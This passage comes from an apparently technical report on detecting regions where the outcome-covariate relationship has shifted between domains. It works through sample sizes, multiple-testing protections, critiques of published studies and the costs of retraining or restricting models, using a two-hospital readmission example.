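If the analyst compares the hospitals' overall rates instead, the gap is only 1.5 points (20% versus 21.5%), and the same formula gives about 11,500 patients per hospital. The overall gap equals the gap in the region multiplied by the region's share of patients, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap. Halving the region's share therefore doubles the sample needed to compare rates inside the region and quadruples the sample needed to compare overall rates.

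An analyst who doesn't know the region has to search for it, say among 100 candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of candidates, so each candidate must pass at the 0.05% level, and z_level rises to 3.48. The region then needs about 320 cases per hospital, or 3,200 patients in all. Other corrections can reduce these numbers when the candidates overlap.

Searching a longer list of candidate regions takes surprisingly few extra cases. Finding the region takes about 500 cases per hospital with 10,000 candidates and 680 with a million. By this formula, comparing overall rates would take fewer cases only if the list had more than about 200 billion regions. The normal approximation is rough that far out, but the conclusion still holds. This is a good reason to search over regions even when the analyst has only a vague idea of where the change is.

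This assumes that the true region is on the list. If the 100 candidates are all single conditions, the best of them is "two or more earlier admissions", which covers 20% of patients and has an average rise of 7.5 points. Finding it takes about 6,000 patients per hospital instead of 3,200, and the resulting rule is half wrong.

The next table shows how the required sample size per hospital depends on the region's share and the size of the change. The last column gives the power of a test on a known region when each hospital has 1,350 patients.

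| Region's share | Rate at source and target | Sample, region known | Sample, one of 100 candidates | Power with 1,350, region known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% and 35% | 1,350 | 3,200 | 80% |
| 5% | 20% and 35% | 2,700 | 6,400 | 51% |
| 2% | 20% and 35% | 6,800 | 16,100 | 24% |
| 10% | 20% and 30% | 2,900 | 6,900 | 48% |
| 10% | 20% and 25% | 10,900 | 26,000 | 16% |
| 2% | 20% and 50% | 1,800 | 4,300 | 68% |

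Showing that the rise exceeds a tolerance of five points, rather than just zero, takes more data. The gap in the formula shrinks from 15 points to 10, so the known region needs about 300 cases per hospital, or 3,000 patients in all.

Usually the source sample is large and the target sample is small. Unlimited source data removes the source's term from the formula, which lowers the number of target cases needed for a known region from about 135 to about 80, but no further. Suppose the source data is unlimited and the target hospital has 500 outcomes, about 50 of them in the region. An analyst who already knows the region will detect the change about 60% of the time, and one who has to search 100 candidate regions will detect it about 10% of the time.

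As a rough comparison on the same example, Hu and Lei's rank test would need about 5,000 test patients per hospital for 80% power, even with a perfect score and a one-sided 5% level. The theoretical version of Massiani and colleagues' kernel test needs about 1,000 patients per hospital at a single combination of covariates. SHIFT's measured power was 56% on a simulated change in 7.8% of cases, but this doesn't translate directly to the example because the change was weaker and there were ten covariates.

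### More covariates and less overlap

The effect of the number of covariates depends on whether the analyst searches over rules or compares each patient with similar patients. In a search over rules, 50 yes/no covariates give 4,900 regions defined by two conditions and 156,800 defined by three. After a Bonferroni correction, detecting a rise from 20% to 35% takes about 475 patients per hospital inside a region with two conditions and about 610 inside one with three. Adding a condition increases the required sample mainly because it makes the region smaller. If each condition holds for 40% of patients, independently of the others, the total sample needed rises from about 3,000 patients per hospital for two conditions to 9,500 for three.

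Finding similar patients to compare becomes much harder as the number of covariates grows. Suppose the analyst splits each covariate into two equal halves and compares patients who fall in the same half on every covariate. With 1,350 patients per hospital and ten independent covariates, about 73% of target patients have at least one source patient to compare with. With 20 covariates, only about 0.1% do. Pairing nearest neighbours, as Chen and colleagues do, gives every patient a partner, but with 20 covariates the partners may be quite different, which leads to false alarms instead of missing comparisons.

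A search over short rules avoids this only by assuming that a short rule describes the change. That assumption makes the search unsuitable for people who want an answer at every covariate value, but it is probably the only one that would give a manager with 50 covariates and 2,000 target patients any statistical power.

Weak overlap has the same effect as a smaller sample. Suppose that inside the region 95% of the source's patients had no emergency visit in the past year and 95% of the target's had at least one. Weighting the source to match the target gives the few source patients with a visit a weight of 19, and detecting the 15-point rise takes about 1,090 cases per hospital inside the region instead of 135. Weighting both samples to Cai and colleagues' shared distribution brings this down to about 710. Where the two domains don't overlap at all, D(x) is undefined and no sample is large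 enough. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines a different quantity that exists even when the domains have no covariate values in common. It uses optimal transport to match source cases to target cases so that the distance between matched covariates is small overall, then averages the distance between the outcome distributions of the matched pairs. This seems useful for judging how far a model's error might rise in a new setting, but it gives one number for the whole population and does not locate a region. The number can also be large when the relationship is the same. If readmission risk rises with age in the same way at both hospitals, and the method matches a source patient of 60 with a target patient of 80, the difference in their risks counts towards the shift.

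### What a shared benchmark would need

The published power figures don't show which method needs the least data, because each study introduced a different kind of change. Massiani and colleagues used a local bump, for example, while Lee and colleagues used a rise in every target case.

A shared benchmark could start from real covariates, such as hospital or census records, and plant changes in regions that the organisers choose and keep secret. The regions should range from perhaps 1% to 20% of cases, and the changes from 5 to 30 points. Some changes should be gradual or depend on many covariates, so that methods based on short rules don't have a built-in advantage. The target samples should have a realistic size, with a few hundred to a few thousand outcomes next to a much larger source sample. Some datasets should have a different mix of cases but no planted change, because poorly fitted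 models cause false alarms there.

The organisers could then count how many target cases each method needs to find the region in 80% of repeated samples, and measure how much of the region its answer covers. They should also report the power of a test that is given the region in advance, since no search can be expected to do better. With 1,000 target outcomes and unlimited source data, this test detects a rise from 20% to 35% in 2% of patients only about 29% of the time, and a search over 100 candidates detects it about 2% of the time. Missing such a region would therefore not be evidence against a method.

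## Whether a region found by searching is real

A search can also return a region where nothing changed. Testing 100 unchanged regions at the 5% level gives about five false findings, as noted in the first section. If the regions do not overlap, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Suppose two hospitals both have a readmission rate of 20% for every kind of patient, and an analyst divides the patients into 100 cells, each with 100 patients from each hospital. The gap between the two observed rates in a cell has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The largest of the 100 gaps is about 15 points on average, which is as large as the real change in the running example.

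Searching also exaggerates real changes. Suppose the rate in one cell rises from 20% to 35%, and the analyst corrects for having tested 100 cells. The observed gap must then be at least about 22 points to be statistically significant. With a true rise of 15 points, this happens about one time in seven, and the estimate is then at least about seven points too high.

### What each protection costs

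With 100 candidate cells, the Bonferroni correction tests each at the 0.05% level, which keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, however the cells overlap. Holm's method gives the same guarantee while gradually loosening the threshold. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The guarantee only requires dividing 0.05 by at least the number of unchanged regions. Holm's method is still doing so when it makes its first false finding, because all its earlier findings are real. The gain is small unless many regions changed, since the threshold only reaches 0.1% after 50 findings.

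The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/100, and reports the k regions with the smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.012, and the rest are much larger. Bonferroni and Holm report one region, and Benjamini–Hochberg reports four. If nothing changed anywhere, every finding is false, so the chance of reporting anything is still at most 5%. The guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way.

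Overlapping regions can make a false discovery rate look better than it is. If the relationship changed for patients "over 65 with two or more earlier admissions", then it also changed on average for "over 65", "over 70 with two or more earlier admissions" and many similar regions, and each counts as a true finding. If a list contains 19 versions of this region and one false region among unrelated patients, only 5% of its regions are false, but one of the two distinct groups of patients it describes is wrong.

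Scan statistics take advantage of the overlap between candidate regions. *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions* (Landa, Qu and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers use them to find areas with unusually high rates of disease. The researchers compute a statistic for each of many groups of neighbouring towns, then compare the largest with the largest they would expect by chance. To compare two hospitals, an analyst can shuffle the hospital labels among similar patients, recompute the statistic for every candidate region, and record the largest. After a thousand shuffles, a region counts as changed if its statistic in the original data exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

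Accounting for correlation between the test statistics barely lowers the threshold below Bonferroni's when the candidates are 100 separate cells. It helps more when candidates overlap, because the statistics for regions such as "over 65" and "over 66" rise and fall together, which leaves fewer independent chances of a false positive. If 100 overlapping candidates behave like 20 independent ones, the threshold drops from 3.48 standard errors to 3.02.

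An analyst can also shuffle the labels and rerun a whole search, such as Algorithm 1. This gives a p-value for whether anything changed, but that p-value does not apply to the particular region the search found. Landa and colleagues make a similar objection to local tests that use a regression model, because the model's value at one covariate value depends on labels from a surrounding neighbourhood that is not known exactly. They therefore fix the neighbourhoods using the covariates alone, before looking at which sample each case came from, and apply a Bonferroni correction over them.

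For a neighbourhood of m equally weighted cases, the statistic is √m times the difference between the target's share of the neighbourhood and its share overall. With N neighbourhoods, it has to exceed √(0.5 × ln(N/0.05)). If the two samples are the same size and a neighbourhood has 200 cases, at least 64% of those cases must come from the target when there are 100 neighbourhoods, and at least 72% when there are seven million. The guarantee holds at any sample size and requires only that the cases be independent.

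As published, the test finds where covariate values became more common, which is covariate shift. To look for a change in readmissions, an analyst could apply it only to patients who returned and compare each patient's label with the domain classifier's probability instead of the overall share. The guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

Sample splitting is the most general protection, but when there is a list of candidates to correct for, it has less power than the correction. Suppose the changed region contains 320 patients per hospital. Testing 100 candidates with a Bonferroni correction finds the region 80% of the time. If the analyst instead uses half the patients to pick the candidate with the strongest evidence, that candidate is the true region about 61% of the time. The other half then confirms it 86% of the time, so splitting finds the region about 53% of the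 time overall.

Splitting the data makes more sense when there is no list of candidate regions. A tree can choose among too many rules to list, and an analyst who has looked at plots of the data cannot say how many regions they would have considered. Splitting works in both cases, which is why SHIFT can test the set marked by any detector. The held-back cases also give an estimate of the change that is not inflated by the search.

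A simultaneous band, like Potthoff's version of the Johnson–Neyman technique, remains valid for any region that an analyst reads off it. The band gets wider as the difference between the two domains is allowed to be more flexible. If the difference is a linear function of the covariates, the band extends about 2.4 standard errors either way with one covariate, 4.4 with ten and 8.3 with fifty. A Bonferroni correction over a million regions needs only 5.5 standard errors either way.

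The table gives the number of patients each hospital needs inside the region for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 35% when searching 100 candidates.

| Protection | Patients per hospital in the region | What stays below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, region known in advance | 135 | Chance of a false alarm in that region |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, if ten of the 100 changed | 235 | Expected share of false findings |
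| Permutation of the maximum, if candidates behave like 20 | 255 | Chance of any false finding |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 320 | Chance of any false finding |
| Half to search, half to test | 490 | Chance of a false alarm in the region picked |
| Band valid for every weighted combination of 100 cells | 2,500 | Chance of any false finding, for every combination |

For a short list of overlapping rules, a permutation test on the maximum statistic seems to be the best choice. Searching with a flexible model requires splitting the sample, which leaves less data for both the search and the test.

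None of these protections shows that the region has the right boundaries. In the running example, "over 65" counts as a true finding because readmissions rose by an average of five points in that group, although two thirds of its patients were unaffected. Landa and colleagues also test averages. They considered testing whether the two samples differ anywhere in a neighbourhood, but then any larger neighbourhood containing a true finding would also be a true finding.

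### A search over 1,010 prediction tasks

Ji and colleagues applied several of these protections in their study of insurance claims, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so the study is a good test of how far the protections go. It covers 242 outcomes: 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. For each outcome, a model predicts whether it will occur within the next three months. Comparing consecutive years from 2015 to 2020 gives five comparisons for each laboratory result and procedure group, but only three for each diagnosis, because confirming that a diagnosis is new takes extra years of history. This makes 1,010 tasks in total.

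The procedure for one task is:

1. Fit one logistic regression to last year's data and one to this year's.
2. Give each of this year's training cases a label showing whether last year's model had the larger loss on it.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label. The cases where it predicts "yes" form the sub-population.
4. On validation cases, check that the sub-population is large enough, that this year's model ranks patients better than last year's inside it, and that it is not also clearly better outside.
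5. On held-out patients, swap the two models' predictions at random 2,000 times and count how often the difference in AUC is larger than the observed one.

Step 5 keeps or swaps all of a patient's records together, because an average patient contributes 34 records, which are not independent. To test for a change across all patients, the analyst skips steps 2 and 3. Ji and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to the p-values and kept only the tasks where the AUC differed by more than 0.01. The validation checks use separate patients, so they can reduce the number of tests without biasing the remaining ones.

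Ninety-eight tasks, or 9.7%, showed a shift across all patients, and 62 of these were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Some of the other shifts came from changes in record-keeping. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function, so low results appeared under a different code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models did equally well on 2018 patients. No correction for multiple testing would have removed this finding, because the recorded outcome really had changed.

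The Medicare example is well supported. Among patients in Medicare plans, the share with an inpatient consultation in the next three months fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019, while among other patients it stayed at 0.4%. The models had no covariate for Medicare membership, but heart failure could serve as a proxy, since almost 2% of Medicare patients had it, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the others. Heart failure was about equally common in both years, so a change in the patient mix does not explain the drop.

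However, this example does not support the sub-population search, because Ji and colleagues found the affected patients without the tree. Inpatient consultation in 2019 was one of the 98 tasks with a shift across all patients. They then compared the two years' regressions and looked for coefficients that were significantly positive in one year and significantly negative in the other. A covariate with no effect in either year meets this criterion by chance about 0.125% of the time, so one would expect about 0.2 false findings among the 144 covariates they compared. They found two, heart failure and hardening of the coronary arteries.

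### What the 93.0% counts

The search that found a shifted sub-population in 93.0% of the tasks could use the outcome itself to define the sub-population. Ji and colleagues explain this choice with the example of doctors who start screening for cancer at 45 instead of 50. Last year's model will miss the cancers that screening now finds, so the affected sub-population is people aged 45 to 50 with a cancer diagnosis.

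That is a reasonable way to describe the old model's mistakes afterwards, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whose prediction to distrust, because nobody can tell whether a patient belongs to this group until the diagnosis is known. "Aged 45 to 50" would be a region in this report's sense, and a doctor could tell in advance who belongs to it.

Using the outcome also undermines the held-out test. Suppose every patient has a 20% chance of readmission in both years, and half arrive on weekdays and half at weekends. By chance, last year's model predicts 18% for weekday patients and 22% for weekend patients, and this year's predicts the reverse. Neither model is better, and the relationship has not changed.

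The model with the higher forecast has the smaller loss if the patient returns and the larger loss if the patient does not. This year's model therefore has the smaller loss for weekday patients who return and weekend patients who do not. A tree that can split on the outcome will learn exactly this group. Everyone in the group who returned came on a weekday and everyone who did not came at a weekend, so within it this year's model has an AUC of 1 and last year's has an AUC of 0.

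The same thing happens on held-out patients, because the analyst uses their outcomes to decide who belongs to the group. The p-value will be as small as 2,000 random swaps allow. The other checks do not help much. The group contains half the patients, which is within the study's size limits, and this year's model does worse outside it. The study also requires both models to rank patients better than chance overall, but one more covariate that predicts readmission would be enough to meet this requirement.

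Testing on held-out data prevents patterns that exist only in the searched data from passing as real findings. It does not help when the group is defined using the outcome. Ji and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the two models do equally well inside the group. That hypothesis is false in this example, so rejecting it is correct. The 5% false discovery rate applies to that hypothesis, not to the claim that the relationship changed.

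Their trial of four types of sub-population model suggests that this may have happened often. They ran the search on five common diagnoses over three years, 15 tasks in all, and counted the sub-populations that passed the test with an AUC difference above 0.01.

| Sub-population model | AUC for predicting the labels | Shifted sub-populations |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.988 | 0 |
| Decision tree | 0.960 | 14 |
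| Random forest | 0.932 | 0 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.959 | 14 |

Logistic regression predicted the labels best but found no shifted sub-populations. Ji and colleagues chose decision trees because they found the most. The trees found shifted sub-populations in 14 of 15 tasks (93%), about the same share as in the full study. So the share of tasks with a shifted sub-population ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model used for the search.

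The artefact in the weekday example would produce this pattern. To learn that group, a model has to reverse its prediction for weekday patients depending on the outcome. A single tree can do this with two splits, and so can gradient-boosted trees, but a logistic regression without interaction terms cannot. A random forest can in principle, but it usually considers only a small random subset of covariates at each split, so with over 15,000 of them it would rarely split on the outcome. This is only a plausible explanation, but running the search again with the covariates alone would test it.

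Ji and colleagues checked whether the labels reflect more than noise for one outcome, training in self-care, in 2016. The losses of the 2015 and 2016 models differed more than the losses of two models fitted to different parts of the 2016 data. However, the two 2016 models shared two thirds of their training patients, so they would have been similar anyway. A stronger check would run the whole search on such pairs of models and count how often it reports a shifted sub-population.

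Ji and colleagues use a baseline that tracks only the old model's score. They did not run it on sub-populations because defining a sub-population requires this year's model. They point out that a tree fitted to the old model's errors alone might find patients for whom that model was already wrong the year before. This is a fair reason, but it means the 93.0% has no baseline to compare with.

The 93.0% is therefore much weaker evidence of local change than it looks, and I would not use it to estimate how often relationships change in some region. The 9.7% does not have this problem.

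### Testing target cases one at a time

Another way to avoid choosing regions is to flag individual target cases, as Wu and colleagues do. A case's p-value is then roughly the share of similar source cases whose outcomes fit the source model at least as badly. Weighting by similarity leaves few source cases for comparison, so *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the other target cases to estimate what is normal at each covariate value, with weights that allow for some of them having changed. It then ranks each target case's result among those of the source cases, which keeps the p-value valid at any sample size.

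The p-values share data in a way that breaks the conditions for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so the method computes a separate rejection threshold for each case, treating that case as if it came from the source. This keeps the expected share of false findings below the chosen limit.

In one simulation, 20% of 1,000 target cases had changed and the limit on the false discovery rate was 20%. Using prediction errors as scores, the new method found 76% of the changed cases, compared with 62% for the earlier one and 57% for a method that ignores similarity. When 10% of the cases had changed, the new method found 12% of them.

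Like the proof for the earlier method, this one assumes equal covariate distributions. In simulations where one covariate's distribution differed, shifting its mean or increasing its variance did not push the false discovery rate over the limit. Reducing its variance tended to raise the rate, which still stayed close to 20% even when the variance was halved. For the earlier method, there is also a bound on the false alarm rate for a single case. The amount by which this bound exceeds the chosen level depends on how much the density ratio varies among the cases that count as similar, so it is small if the patient mix differs only gradually.

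A more basic problem is that a single yes/no outcome provides very little evidence. In the two-hospital example, 20% of source patients return, so a target patient who returns has a p-value of at least about 0.2, whatever region they are in. The method would therefore never flag anyone, even with thousands of patients in the changed region. In a simulation where the relationship between a yes/no outcome and the covariate was completely reversed for the changed cases, the method found fewer than half of them.

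The method suits outcomes where a single case can be clearly abnormal, such as a fraudulent payment or an extremely expensive hospital stay. An analyst could look for a region where the flagged cases cluster. But the method flags cases partly by their outcomes, so the analyst would still need a rule that uses only covariates and would have to test it on other cases.

### Checking a region on later cases

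The most direct way to settle whether a region is real is to write down the rule, the direction of the change and the tolerance, then test that one rule on cases nobody has looked at. This test needs no correction for searching, so it requires only 135 patients per hospital, the same number as for a region known in advance.

The estimate from the search is likely to be too high, so the analyst should not use it to plan this test. If the search estimated a rise of 22 points, the usual formula would give a sample size of about 65 patients per hospital. With a true rise of 15 points, a test of that size would detect the rise only about half the time, and a failure would be weak evidence that the region is not real.

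Testing a region on held-out patients from the same year shows whether the relationship had changed in that year, while testing it on patients from the next year shows whether the change lasted. Many of the shifts in the insurance claims began with the pandemic, so a region found in 2020 could be real and still fail to replicate in 2022.

To judge a search method itself, rather than one region, researchers would have to follow up many of the regions it finds. Suppose each follow-up has an 80% chance of confirming a real region and a 2.5% chance of confirming a false one in the same direction. If a share r of the regions is real, about 0.8r + 0.025(1 − r) of them should replicate. A replication rate of 60% would then mean that about 74% of the regions were real.

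The insurance claims would allow such a study. Researchers could fit the trees on 2017 and 2018 data without access to the outcome, then check on 2019 patients whether the 2018 model still beats the 2017 model inside each region. They could also run the search on two random halves of the same year's patients, where any region it finds is false. If a search with a stated 5% error rate found a region in more than about ten of 100 such runs, its protection against false findings would not be working.

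## Using regions to collect data, retrain or restrict a model

If a region is confirmed on later cases, the hospital could gather more outcomes from patients in the region, update the model for those patients only, or stop relying on the model there. The corresponding alternatives that need no region are to gather outcomes at random, retrain the model for everyone, or switch it off. A region is worth finding only if acting on it beats the alternative by enough to justify the search.

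### Collecting outcomes from the region

Outcomes from the target are often the scarcest data. A hospital, for example, has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back. Liu and colleagues tested whether Algorithm 1 can show which target cases to collect when only a few can be collected. They trained five types of model on 20,000 people in California and then added 250 people from Puerto Rico, drawn either at random from the whole target or only from the region in the XGBoost rule. That region covers women with degrees who work full time in certain occupations. They report that the cases from the region improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones did. Wang and colleagues, the same four researchers, repeated the comparison with 100, 200 and 300 added cases and describe the improvement as stable.

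They published these results as bar charts without numbers, so the size of the gain is unclear. The same models' accuracy before they saw any Puerto Rican data is available from the main benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 68.9% |
| Random forest | 81.1% | 72.9% |
| LightGBM | 81.2% | 71.4% |
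| XGBoost | 81.4% | 71.7% |

All five are less accurate than a rule that predicts "under $50,000" for everyone. That rule would be right for 89.4% of Puerto Ricans in these data, while the best of the 22 methods in the benchmark reached 73.6%. The rule is useless for finding high earners, which is a reason to distrust accuracy here. But a random sample of 250 people would estimate the overall share earning under $50,000 to within about four points, and an analyst could use that estimate to lower every forecast at once. A sample from the region gives no estimate for the rest of the population. Random sampling followed by this correction would be a much stronger baseline than random sampling followed by ordinary retraining.

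Random cases from the target domain can also help in choosing a model's settings. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings by accuracy on target data, instead of source data, substantially improved the tree ensembles and the robust methods. This requires a sample that represents the whole target domain.

Pooling the source and target data with equal weight may also explain part of the region's advantage. In the two-hospital example, 2,000 of the 20,000 source patients are in the region, and their readmission rate is 20%. Adding 250 random target patients adds about 25 to the region and raises the pooled rate there to 20.2%. Adding 250 target patients from the region raises it to 21.7%. The true rate in the region at the target hospital is 35%, so both forecasts stay well below it, but the region sample moves the forecast about nine times as far. Giving the target cases more weight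 would make better use of both samples. Used alone, the 250 region cases estimate the 35% rate with a standard error of 3 points, compared with 9.5 points for the 25 random ones, so sampling from the region would still be better if the region is correct.

If the region is wrong, the 250 cases come from people for whom the relationship between outcome and covariates did not change, and the hospital learns nothing about the people for whom it did. Splitting the 250 cases between the region and the whole population would limit this loss.

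The comparison also leaves out the labelled cases needed to find the region. Algorithm 1 needs target outcomes, and Liu and colleagues had 4,000 cases from after deployment. An organisation with thousands of labelled target cases can train on all of them, and another 250 may then make little difference, wherever they come from. A fair comparison would set a search on 4,000 cases followed by 250 from the region against 4,250 cases chosen at random.

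All of this evidence comes from one pair of places. The results for the five types of model and the repeats with other sample sizes are not independent confirmations, because they all share the same region and target population. Liu and colleagues call the result preliminary, which seems right.

### Looking for what the data leave out

An analyst can instead use a region to look for a missing variable, as Liu and colleagues did when they added English proficiency. Accuracy rose from about 72% to 80% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California, so the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. (The accuracies printed on the published chart give drops of 9.6 and 1.8 points.) All 22 methods improved in Puerto Rico, so this gain is much better documented than the one from targeted sampling.

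The same covariate did not significantly improve the model in South Dakota. Liu and colleagues take this as a warning that a covariate that helps for one target may not help for another. The result also fits the language explanation, since few South Dakotans have limited English and the covariate can therefore explain little there. Something else must account for the model's losses in that state, where 27% of people in the data earn more than $50,000, compared with 41% in California.

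*When Shift Happens* makes a broader argument for this reading. It attributes two puzzling findings to hidden confounding, meaning unrecorded variables that influence both the covariates and the outcome. The first is that ordinary training often does as well as methods designed for new settings. The second is that models do better in new settings when they use every available covariate, including those that don't cause the outcome. If hidden confounding is the explanation, adding covariates is a sensible first response to an outcome-conditional shift, even without a region to indicate which ones to add.

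But a smaller drop in accuracy does not show that the relationship is now the same in both places. Suppose 90% of Californian graduates speak English well, and 60% of those who do earn more than $50,000, compared with 20% of those who don't. In Puerto Rico, 20% of graduates speak English well, and 30% of those who do earn more than $50,000, compared with 10% of those who don't. At either level of English, a Puerto Rican graduate is half as likely as a Californian one to earn that much.

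Without the language covariate, the Californian model predicts "over $50,000" for every graduate and is right for 56% of graduates in California and 14% in Puerto Rico. With the covariate, it predicts "over $50,000" only for good English speakers and is right for 62% of graduates in California and 78% in Puerto Rico. Accuracy is now 16 points higher in Puerto Rico than in California, instead of 42 points lower, although the relationship given English proficiency still differs between the two places in both proficiency groups. Any covariate that lowers the forecasts for most Puerto Ricans would have a similar effect.

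Liu and colleagues assume that, "roughly speaking", the outcome given the covariates and English proficiency is similar in the two places. An analyst could check this by rerunning Algorithm 1 or a conditional two-sample test with English proficiency added as a covariate. If English proficiency fully explained the original difference, the check should find no remaining difference.

The missing information can also be about how a hospital recorded a variable. Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to the readmission model from the academic hospital, using 27 covariates for 7,468 patients there and 6,515 at the safety-net hospital. The covariate-shift test flagged a subgroup containing 41.8% of the safety-net patients, in which the model's accuracy fell by 15.4%. SHIFT's variable-level tests identified the number of emergency department encounters as the best explanation for both the covariate shift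 and the outcome-conditional shift.

Singh and colleagues read this as a sign that the two hospitals might define the variable differently. Suppose one hospital counts visits over the past year and the other only over the past six months. Patients at the second hospital will have lower counts, which is a covariate shift. They will also be sicker than patients with the same count at the first hospital, so the relationship between the count and readmission will seem to have changed. The researchers checked the data extraction and found that it did differ between the hospitals.

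After they corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. This is good evidence that the extraction caused at least part of the problem, but weaker evidence that the problem is gone, for the reasons given when SHIFT was introduced. The main text also doesn't report the model's accuracy after the correction or a new result for outcome-conditional shift.

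Still, this was probably the most useful finding in either study. Correcting an extraction error requires no new outcome data, and both hospitals can keep using one model. Retraining for the affected patients might have recovered the same accuracy, but it would have built the error into the model, which would then fail once somebody fixed the extraction. But the clue came from a variable's name, and the region itself added little.

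### Retraining only inside the region

Singh and colleagues compared updates directly in their insurance study. They trained a neural network on 3,166 people in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in the subgroup that SHIFT identified as having outcome-conditional shift, which contained half of the Louisianans. They sorted the 34 covariates into five categories and found that a change involving only the demographic covariates could explain the drop in accuracy. TE-VIM, another method for ranking variables, identified employment instead.

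They then tried three updates. The first retrained the model for everyone with all the covariates, and the second retrained it for everyone with respect to the employment variables. The third, a targeted update, changed the model only for the marked subgroup and only with respect to the demographic variables. The table gives each model's AUC as a percentage, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Everyone in Louisiana | Subgroup where the original model did badly |
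|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) |
| Retrained on employment variables | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) |

The targeted update did best overall, by 1.8 points, but its interval overlaps those of the two general updates. The difference could still be significant, because the researchers presumably scored all the models on the same people, and people who are hard to predict for one model are usually hard for another. A gap of 1.8 points would be well within chance if the errors of the two estimates were independent, but significant if their correlation were above about 0.6, which is quite likely. An interval for the difference would have shown whether it was significant.

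Within the subgroup where the original model did badly, the targeted update and general retraining performed almost equally, at 67.7 and 67.3. The overall gain therefore probably comes from leaving predictions for people outside the subgroup unchanged. Singh and colleagues make this argument and say that the general updates harmed some subgroups.

Their evidence for the harm is less convincing. They looked for a subgroup where general retraining had made predictions much worse and found one where the retrained model's AUC was 41.8, below the 50 that guessing would give. The targeted update scored 66.4 there. In a subgroup where the employment update did badly, the scores were 63.7 and 65.0. They picked both subgroups because a rival update did badly there, and they show none picked because the targeted update did badly. Even if two models were equally good, each would look worse in subgroups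 picked for its failures. The intervals are also very wide, 24.6 to 59.2 for general retraining and 46.8 to 83.6 for the targeted update.

The targeted update also differs from general retraining in both the people and the variables it covers. Updating the demographic variables for everyone might have worked just as well, in which case restricting the update to the subgroup added nothing. Updating all the variables within the subgroup would also have been a useful comparison.

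A targeted update can be expected to help when target data are scarce, because full retraining replaces forecasts that were right with noisier ones. Suppose the patients in the two-hospital example fall into ten equal groups, one of which is the region, and the old model is exactly right for the other nine. Retraining replaces each group's forecast with the rate observed among its target patients. The table gives the typical error of the forecasts (the root mean square distance from the true risk) in percentage points.

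| Action | 1,000 target outcomes | 10,000 target outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Retrain for everyone | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Update the changed region only | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Update an unchanged group by mistake | 4.9 | 4.8 |

With 1,000 outcomes, general retraining barely improves on the old model, and updating the right region is far better than either. Updating one region gives a lower average squared error than general retraining if the analyst has at least a 34% chance of having picked the right region. With 10,000 outcomes, general retraining works well, and that chance would have to be about 94% for updating one region to be better.

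Retraining for everyone is therefore the safer choice once there is plenty of target data. A region is most useful when target data is scarce, which is also when it is hardest to find. An update that pulls every change towards zero, such as SGShift's, is a compromise between retraining for everyone and updating only within a region. In the insurance study, the target had almost four times as many people as the source, whereas the target is usually the smaller of the two. By this reasoning a targeted update should have had little advantage, which makes the reported gain more interesting but also more worth replicating.

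If the source hospital also keeps using the model, no single forecast is right for both hospitals in the region, where the risk is 20% at one and 35% at the other. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from each would forecast 27.5%, which is wrong by 7.5 percentage points at both. Liu and colleagues note that under an outcome-conditional shift, a model may have to do worse in one domain to do well in another. The hospitals can avoid this by keeping separate versions of the model or by adding a covariate for the hospital, which matters only inside the region.

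### Restricting the model

Updating a model takes time, and meanwhile a hospital may not want staff to rely on forecasts it knows to be wrong. The simplest response is to switch the model off. Ji and colleagues cite an alert at the University of Michigan Hospital that warned staff of patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 it began to give false alerts because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the hospital had to switch it off.

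A hospital can switch the model off within hours, without searching for a region. That was probably the better choice in the first weeks of a pandemic, because any region the hospital found might have been out of date before it had enough outcomes to confirm it. But then no patient benefits from the model, including the nine tenths in the two-hospital example for whom it was still right.

A narrower restriction withholds the forecast inside the region or requires a staff member to review it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tried this, so the case for it rests on a hypothetical calculation. Suppose the target hospital phones a patient after discharge when the forecast is above 25%. A call costs $100 and prevents one in ten readmissions, and a readmission costs $4,000. The call saves an average of $80 for a patient with a 20% risk, which is $20 less than it costs, and $140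 for a patient with a 35% risk, which is $40 more than it costs. The model forecasts 20% for everyone, so the hospital phones nobody, including the patients with a 35% risk.

If 10,000 patients leave the hospital each year and 1,000 of them are in the region, failing to notice the change costs $40,000 a year. Phoning everyone in a false region of the same size costs $20,000 a year. Phoning everyone in a suspected region is therefore worthwhile if the region has more than a one-in-three chance of being real.

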